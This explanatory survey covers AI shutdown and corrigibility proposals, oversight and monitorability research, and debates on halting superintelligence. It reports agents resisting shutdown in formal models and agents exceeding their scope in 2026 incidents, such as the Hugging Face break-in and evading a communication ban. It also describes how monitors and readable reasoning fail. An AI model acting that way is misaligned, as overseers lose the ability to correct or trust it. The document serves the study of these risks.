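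### The off-switch game

Utility indifference is meant to make an agent indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues, instead proposes giving the agent a reason to keep the switch working. The robot in the paper aims to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow it or press the off switch.

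Suppose the robot thinks that its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the person always judges correctly, the options are worth:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person prevents the harmful action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has a reason to keep the off switch working because a press gives it information about what the person wants. It would still protect itself from lightning, because a strike gives it no information about whether it is doing something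 wrong.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person blocks a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8 and the robot waits. At 40% it is worth 3.2, so the robot acts without asking. That can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Their own model of human error differs slightly in that mistakes are more common when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

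A robot that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, then acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), which is lower if there is any chance *e* that the person makes a mistake. Even a robot that estimates a 99% chance that the action is good defers only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot will probably become more confident as it learns about people, so its reason to defer will weaken.

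The robot has more reason to defer when the possible harm is greater. Suppose it is still 99% confident but thinks that a bad outcome would be worth −1,000 instead of −20. Acting without asking now has an expected value slightly below zero, and deferring is the best choice as long as the person errs less than about half the time. The danger is therefore a robot that is wrongly sure no disaster is possible.

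This is also the situation in which people most need an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), on the wider framework behind the game, gives the example of a robot with a sign error in its picture of what people value, which might go on ignoring its operators because, as far as it can tell, they are mistaken. Yet a shutdown button is meant to work after every other safeguard has failed. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who wanted to switch it off to stop it drugging everyone.

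In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth challenges the game's assumptions about how the robot reasons. The proof relies on a result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But this result does not apply to every reasonable agent. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent may also refuse information if it does not assign precise probabilities, or if it doubts that it will revise its beliefs correctly. This doubt would be realistic, because exact revision often takes too much computation even for powerful computers.

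Neth then supposes that the robot does value information but may misread what the person wants. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking. A bad microphone could cause that much error, and so could Alice lying or deceiving herself. Even if Rob values her answer, he could hear her refuse, decide that she probably doesn't mean it, and book anyway.

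The threshold is so low because Rob gains little by asking and a wrong hotel booking does not matter much. The game was meant to spare developers from specifying exactly what people want. But Neth concludes from the example that if answers can be misleading, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Neth thinks this is part of a general dilemma. Researchers can prove that an AI will defer if they make strong assumptions, but real systems may not satisfy them. They can prove much less from weaker assumptions that fit more systems.

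### Agents that do not care how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a safeguard meant to work even if an agent has the wrong goals and does not care what people think. Thornley calls it a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Developers would train the agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where a run is everything the agent does before it shuts down.

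Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with the chips to mint without. The agent is more extreme, because no improvement to a longer run, however large, makes it prefer that run to a shorter one. Thornley's earlier result, that useful agents nearly always care when they shut down, does not apply to agents with such gaps in their preferences.

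The table shows a simplified version of one of his examples, in which an agent's only goal is to make paperclips. Resisting shutdown takes time that the agent could have spent making another paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

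An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips each choice produces, and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown produces more paperclips whether the run is short or long, so the agent allows it while still valuing paperclips just as much.

The argument assumes that resisting shutdown uses some of the agent's resources, as it nearly always does. Thornley discusses some exceptions, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that was the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect that resisting would lead to far more paperclips if it runs for a long time. Thornley thinks such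 an agent would put very few resources into resisting and would probably fail.

New agents are a problem for this design as well. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which reports the experiments below, concedes in an online summary that nothing in the design guarantees that the agent won't build helpers that resist shutdown. But the summary argues that an exact copy would share the agent's indifference to how long it runs, and that making a helper without that indifference would probably require a new training process. It adds that the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would be likely to notice.

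The training method is fairly simple. The agent goes through the same small environment many times and earns less for choosing a length of run that it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *i* is the number of the current attempt, and *a* is how many times the agent has chosen this length before. λ is a number below one. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. On the fifth attempt, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.81, and a short run multiplies it by about 1.23. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much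 as possible in that run.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents that each learned a single gridworld, a small board where an agent moves from square to square. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and tested them on 200 boards that were not used in training. Each board contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown.

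The table gives the results for two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the run length it chooses. "Neutrality" is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary rewards | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new rewards | 0.74 | 0.75 |
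| A2C, ordinary rewards | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new rewards | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Thorstad calls these agents near-optimal. That description is generous, because an agent would score a neutrality of 0.75 if it chose one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%. The new rewards made the agents collect a larger share of the coins on unfamiliar boards, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random stops an agent from memorising the boards it trained on.

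The method worked better on small language models, which chose almost perfectly at random between the best short run and the best long run. Cullen and colleagues then asked two models whether they would influence when they were shut down if, as in the paperclip example, this raised their average score but lowered their score for each length of run. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is encouraging because neither model had trained on questions of this kind. But Thornley's theory requires an agent never to do this, and the models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when that would have improved its score in every run, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the effect on its score.

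### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. A longer run often lets an agent do more good, and an agent that does not care about this will miss opportunities. In one of the example boards, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, gets 3 on average. It still receives the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length of run. If the larger coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 51. With two lengths of run, the neutral agent can therefore lose almost half of what it could have collected, and with more lengths it can lose more.

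Thorstad compares the agent to a man who refuses to pay taxes because he would rather keep his money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that refusing makes jail more likely. Thornley replies that his agent is not making this mistake. He discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a driver's car for $10. The driver prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a broken one, whereas Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent still loses the coins, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

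Thornley's agents can still plan ahead. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 today, or earn nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down tonight, and waiting is better if it runs until tomorrow, so comparing the choices separately for each length of run does not determine which one the agent should make. Thornley adds a rule that the agent sums each choice's value over the possible lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2, and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It would wait even if it knew that people would almost certainly switch it off tonight. During training, developers can change how much each length counts, but the agent will not adjust this itself when the chance of shutdown changes.

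How much performance a system would lose by being indifferent to the length of its run depends on its job. An office assistant whose employer decides when it starts and stops would lose little, while a system that has to keep itself working without supervision for years could lose a great deal. Thorstad argues more broadly that developers should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept this "safety tax". That is reasonable for a routine product but less convincing for a system that could do irreversible damage, because proof that the problem is serious may come too late.

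### Agents that want to shut down

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. Its developers would control the off switch and let it shut down in return for useful work. The main advantage is that the goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI works out how to escape human control, it will use that ability to switch itself off rather than to harm people. The usual instrumental reason to stay in operation then mostly benefits people, because the AI wants to keep running only until it can shut down.

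Soares and colleagues object that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. It may threaten a power station, for example, if that gets it shut down sooner than finishing its work would. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. Their design may be a good way to test for dangerous abilities in a secure laboratory, where pressing the button does no harm. It seems riskier once the system can reach things that people badly want to protect. It is also awkward for a product, because a capable AI may find a way to switch itself off before it has done much work.

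### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on written descriptions of the behaviour they want, which they use in training. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, and generally to put this ahead of its other values and of being helpful when they conflict.

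Anthropic says Claude may disagree with the company, object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a "conscientious objector". But Claude should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic wants this to hold even when resisting would be the right thing to do. It acknowledges that this could have real drawbacks but accepts them, because people cannot yet check whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust.

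The constitution also says that if someone steals Claude's weights, or an employee trains it without authorisation, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, escape or resist shutdown, because Anthropic does not want Claude's opinion of the people in charge to become an excuse for doing so. Claude could therefore refuse to help the burglar, but should not try to stop him from switching it off.

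OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, puts more weight on instructions. It ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. A model should pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. OpenAI forbids it to adopt self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. When a model works by itself for a long time, OpenAI wants it to stay within an agreed scope, including a point where the work stops unless somebody renews permission.

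The phrase "ends in themselves" does not cover Russell's coffee robot, which resists shutdown only as a means to an end. The agreed scope therefore has to rule out such behaviour, which works only if the model respects the scope when it gets in the way of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not stay within its scope when it broke into Hugging Face. A company document states the developer's aim, but only experiments can show whether training has achieved it.

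### Obedience or good values

Some researchers worry most about an AI with bad values that nobody can correct, while others worry more about a perfectly obedient AI in the hands of a bad person. If a general who controls a fully corrigible system orders it to help him seize power, it will. An AI that acts on its own values might refuse if those values are good, but if they are wrong, it could resist the people trying to repair it just as firmly.

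| Kind of system | With responsible people in control | With a malicious person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys fully | People can correct its faults | Helps with whatever the person wants |
| Has good values and resists | Does good work, but may resist a mistaken correction | Refuses and protects itself |
| Has bad values and resists | Nobody can correct it | Nobody can correct it |
| Refuses what it thinks wrong, but never resists | People can correct its faults | Refuses until the person retrains or replaces it |

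The case for obedience is that people cannot reliably tell a system with good values from one with bad values. Both may behave well for years, until a serious disagreement arises. The power to correct a system may prevent a catastrophe if its values are bad. People lose fairly little by keeping that power over a system with good values, because they will seldom need to use it.

One argument for giving AI systems good values is that someone will always control an obedient system, and that person may not deserve that control. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders suggests that many people who fear misaligned AI share this worry. Anthropic adds in its constitution that a model that has learned only to conform would have no other values to restrain it if it stopped conforming.

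Technical designs differ in whether a system's deference depends on its values. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it wants what is good for the person, so it may stop deferring if it is mistaken about what is good. Thornley's agent allows shutdown whatever it values, so the design protects better against bad values but does not protect against a bad controller. Anthropic tries to combine the two approaches by giving Claude values of its own and a separate commitment to oversight, hoping that each will limit the damage if the other fails.

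Letting an AI refuse instructions but not resist correction is probably the best available compromise while nobody can verify an AI's values. Its refusals stop a criminal who has only ordinary access to the system, but not someone who can retrain it. A thief with Claude's weights could train away its refusals, and Anthropic has asked Claude not to resist retraining even then. Protection against such people has to come from outside the model, for example from better security for the weights and rules requiring several people to approve any change to its training.

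## How people could keep oversight of systems more capable than themselves

Even if an AI system accepts correction, someone has to notice when it goes wrong. An overseer has to understand what the system is doing, judge whether that is right, and step in before it does harm. All three get harder as systems become faster and more capable. Some researchers want to build a different kind of AI that would be easier to oversee, and some want to give AI better motives. Others think ordinary safeguards will be enough if people use them.

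### Why oversight gets harder

Suppose a team of AI agents takes 10,000 actions in an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Developers therefore use AI models to monitor other models and flag suspicious actions for a person to review.

Because harmful actions are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million. After dismissing a hundred false alarms, a reviewer may check the next alarm less carefully.

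An overseer can also watch every step and still not know whether the work is good. A computer can check a formal proof that no human understands, but there is no similar check for a business strategy or a plan for making the next AI safe. People may have to wait years to find out whether the strategy or plan was right, or rely on another AI's opinion of it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, defines a system's "monitorability" in a *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), AISI describes monitoring as one part of oversight, along with testing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards.

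### How far oversight has weakened

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can show an overseer what a model is planning before it acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety. They warned that monitoring the text would miss some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the opportunity.

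The early evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning. This makes it hard for them to hide a plan from anyone reading it.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as pretraining improved their text prediction, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Developers use all of these methods to make models more capable, so Wang and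 colleagues expect the chain of thought to become less useful to overseers as models improve.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties overseers rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and monitors that see only a model's actions miss more than they used to. AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

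These findings are about models' capabilities and don't show that models are hiding anything. But they give overseers less reason to feel reassured when a model's reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in how useful models' written reasoning is to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models that had shown this decline, and it helped with all three. Companies would still have to show that the method works on their largest models and be willing to pay for it.

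### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio argues that people should stop building AI agents, or at least stop relying on them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. That year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to a theory in which a new drug has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to a rival theory in which the chance is 50%. Taking both theories into account, it reports a risk of about 5%, rather than the 0.1% it would report if it relied only on the more likely one. At 5%, a sensible doctor would want more tests.

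Bengio and colleagues would use such a system to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. The risk limit would have to be very strict. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of harm, an agent taking a million actions a day could still cause up to ten harmful events a day on average. Estimating such small risks accurately is difficult, especially if the agent is more capable than the guardrail and makes plans that are hard to follow.

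A system without goals is also easy to turn into part of an agent. Somebody can ask it which action would most increase a company's profits, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The result would be an agent that uses Scientist AI's intelligence to pursue a goal set by a few lines of ordinary code. Companies have a strong incentive to build such agents because customers pay for finished work. Bengio therefore has to explain both how to build a very capable adviser and why people would leave it as one.

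### LeCun's built-in guardrails

LeCun wants agents that aren't based on language models. Training makes a language model less likely to give a forbidden answer but doesn't make it impossible. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the plan with the lowest "cost". The cost measures how badly a plan does on its task and on other objectives that engineers build in, some of which can be guardrails. With such a guardrail, a domestic robot holding a kitchen knife would reject any plan that involved waving its arms near people.

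This would be an improvement if the guardrails were right. But a planner searches for the best plan it can find, so in effect it also searches for mistakes in its guardrails. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful shortcuts that finish the task faster than any harmless plan. If the guardrail catches 99 of the harmful plans, the planner chooses the remaining one because it is the fastest plan left, and the guardrail has failed to prevent harm despite catching 99% of the harmful plans.

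LeCun expects engineers to fix such gaps as they appear. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, he said only incompetent designers would build a machine without a way to add new terms to its objectives, and compared these additions to the laws that restrain people. Like his comparison with jet aircraft, this assumes that early failures will be small. It also assumes that the machine will let people change its objectives, but a machine that plans ahead may have a reason to prevent the change if it predicts that a new rule would make its current objectives harder to meet.

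### Russell and Hinton on what machines should want

Russell thinks any fixed objective is dangerous, because people will leave something out of it. In *Human Compatible* he proposes three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. The off-switch game is a simple model of why such a machine might let people stop it.

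Human behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want, though. A man who buys cigarettes a week after promising to give up may prefer smoking, or he may be failing to act on a preference to quit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that no amount of observation can separate a person's preferences from his mistakes without some assumption about how people make mistakes. If engineers choose a bad assumption, the machine may assign high confidence to the wrong preferences, and more data will not correct the error. People's preferences also conflict, so someone has to decide how the machine should weigh them. Nobody has shown how to give a large language model the kind of uncertainty Russell describes.

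Hinton has less faith that people can stay in charge of something much cleverer than themselves. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it still cares about people when it is more powerful than they are. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same event, disagreed with the comparison and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

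Her objection is serious. A good mother takes the scissors away from a screaming child, and she doesn't let him decide whether she stays in charge. An AI that loved people this way might overrule them for their own good, and they would have no way to correct it if it was wrong about what was good for them. Hinton could answer that this is still much better than an AI that doesn't care. But evolution gave mothers their instincts over millions of years, and developers would need a way to check that an AI really cares about people before they give it power they can't take back.

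### Christiano's call for stronger alignment first

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop its method of training models on human feedback, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The foundation also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI.

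Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks companies may soon automate AI research completely, in several months to several years. In the six months after that, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. He thinks the recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. Rapid progress would make alignment harder and leave less room for mistakes.

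Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that the risk rises to about 6% a year after the first. He doesn't believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in *An Alien Mind* (2026) for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

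Christiano's best-known idea for overseeing stronger systems is *amplification*, which he proposed with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with harder questions. People would never have to judge anything far beyond their abilities in a single step. However, some problems are hard to divide, and errors can build up over many rounds. If each round has a 98% chance of preserving the assistant's good intentions, the chance of preserving them through ten rounds is about 82%.

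Christiano's new position also has limits. A reader of his statement pointed out that OpenAI has told California's attorney general that the committee can halt a model's release. Another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, which happen before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. Christiano wants developers to slow down where necessary, so he needs a way to influence what the company does internally as well as what it releases.

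### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think these proposals start from a mistaken view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, and they write in a heading of a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the word "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

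Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between a system's *capability*, which is what it can do, and its *power*, which is its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, people lose control only if growing capability gives AI systems great power and those systems then use it against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly assume that AI systems will gain great power, and try to use alignment to prevent them from using it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining that power. A highly capable system has very little power if it needs approval to move money, change its own permissions or run machinery.

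They also doubt that AI will become far more capable than people. Humans have always become more capable by using tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They think few important tasks are like chess, where the machine is so much better that a human partner adds almost nothing. Their boldest prediction is that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

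Control, in their view, does not have to mean either trusting a model's values or having a person approve every action. They reject the second option because reviewers would turn into rubber stamps or their company would lose to a less careful one. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Each system gets only the access it needs for its job.
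- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a limit.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems watch the more capable ones.

They expect supervising AI, and specifying exactly what it should do, to become a large part of human work, much as factory workers who once made things by hand now run and inspect the machines. They also expect market forces to help, because an AI that people can't control makes too many expensive mistakes. For example, Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that markets did much less to make social media safe, partly because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm.

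They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. As an example of a system that takes orders too literally, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they argue, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gives it an important job. They treat deception as an engineering problem and say that better AI will also help people detect it.

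The AI Futures Project published the fullest reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in one version of its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it doesn't think control will hold against much more capable AI. It points out that an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

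They also say that the least cautious users, rather than the most careful institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, yet in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. This weakens the paperclip example, because people may give a system important work before it has passed any formal test.

The argument about speculative risk is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. Their own example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance might well have been zero, and later observations ruled out the impact, but astronomers did not ignore it in the meantime. Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to investigate quickly.

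### Normal technology and the incidents of 2026

Incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026 were a hard test for this view. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite a ban, and others attacked a software repository. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

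The first admission matters most because the original argument relied on organisations refusing to give a system power until it had proved itself, and these agents did their damage during the tests meant to show whether they were safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that events support much of their framework. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that more money for control would now do more good than more money for alignment. The agents were bad at hiding their activity and far from able to cause serious harm, yet the public reaction was fierce. That fits their expectation that warning signs will appear gradually, while people can still respond. They add that control remains unsolved and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

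AISI's experience supports both sides. During one of its cybersecurity tests, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI is a public body with no product to sell and a staff of safety specialists, so commercial haste can't fully explain such incidents. But it responded with ordinary measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. As it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran, and by October it could resume most of its work.

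The decline in monitorability is a bigger problem for the 2025 essay's argument. Nearly every safeguard it lists works better when people can see what a system is doing, and AISI's results suggest that they will see less. AI may improve the detection of deception, as the essay predicted, but so far AISI's tests show detection getting harder. Slow detection also weakens market pressure on companies to prevent harm. If OpenAI needed days to trace a break-in to its own models, a victim with less evidence might never find out whom to blame. That makes AI agents look more like social media, where harm is hard to trace, than like cars.

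Their prediction that people would keep specifying and supervising the work has held up better. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers still chose the tasks they gave to agents, and the agents often could not finish them alone. In a note on Anthropic's measurements of AI progress, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify clearly, while people do the hard-to-define work in between. He thinks this bottleneck is good because it gives people regular chances to intervene.

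Narayanan makes one large exception, for AI systems that improve themselves in a fully closed loop. People could then lose those chances, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the summary of a talk he gave in Seoul in July, he says the framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity. His view is closer to Christiano's than their reputations suggest, since both think people could lose control once AI research is fully automated. Christiano thinks that point may be only months away, whereas Narayanan expects progress to remain gradual even when AI does nearly all the separate tasks.

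The bottleneck also slows research down, so a company in a race has a reason to remove it. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in their 2025 essay that the risks of handing over too much would act as a natural check, and they now want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Liability should make a company careful about accidents it could afford to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster with damages many times larger than the company could pay, because most of the cost would fall on other people.

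## Proposals to stop the development of superintelligence

Supporters of a development halt want governments to stop companies from building more capable AI systems until researchers know how to control them. Proposals for better oversight or stricter liability would let that development continue. Since 2023, proposals for a halt have grown from an open letter calling for a six-month pause to a bill in the US Senate and a draft international agreement.

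### The argument for a halt

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. People could not recover from losing control of one.
3. Safety research will not solve the problem in time while companies are racing each other.
4. Governments can enforce a halt.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend all four in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they take a similar view of how training goes wrong. They think humanity would probably survive most other dangers from AI, such as misuse and economic upheaval, but not systems capable of disempowering people permanently.

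Even people who work on AI safety disagree about the third premise. Some, including members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hope AI systems will do much of the safety research, in which case a short halt might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work if developers were far more careful than they are now. But the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

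The more dangerous someone thinks superintelligence is, the less sure they need to be that a halt can be enforced before they support one. Suppose a halt has a one in five chance of holding and would remove the whole risk if it held. Someone who puts the risk at 95% expects the attempt to reduce it by 19 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 5% expects a reduction of one point, and might reasonably think that too little to justify a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support a halt that will probably fail, while a moderate pessimist needs better evidence that it would work. The calculation assumes that a failed halt does no harm, but it could if careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on.

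Other supporters of a halt don't need to accept all four premises. A person who fears mass unemployment or an AI-equipped dictatorship could want a halt even if engineers knew exactly how to control AI, though the halt would still need to be enforceable. Scher and colleagues expect some support of this kind, since a halt would also reduce those dangers.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

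In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Six months might be long enough to write some rules, but not to solve a problem he expected to take decades. In an essay for *Time* magazine that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power used for training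 as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in an air strike.

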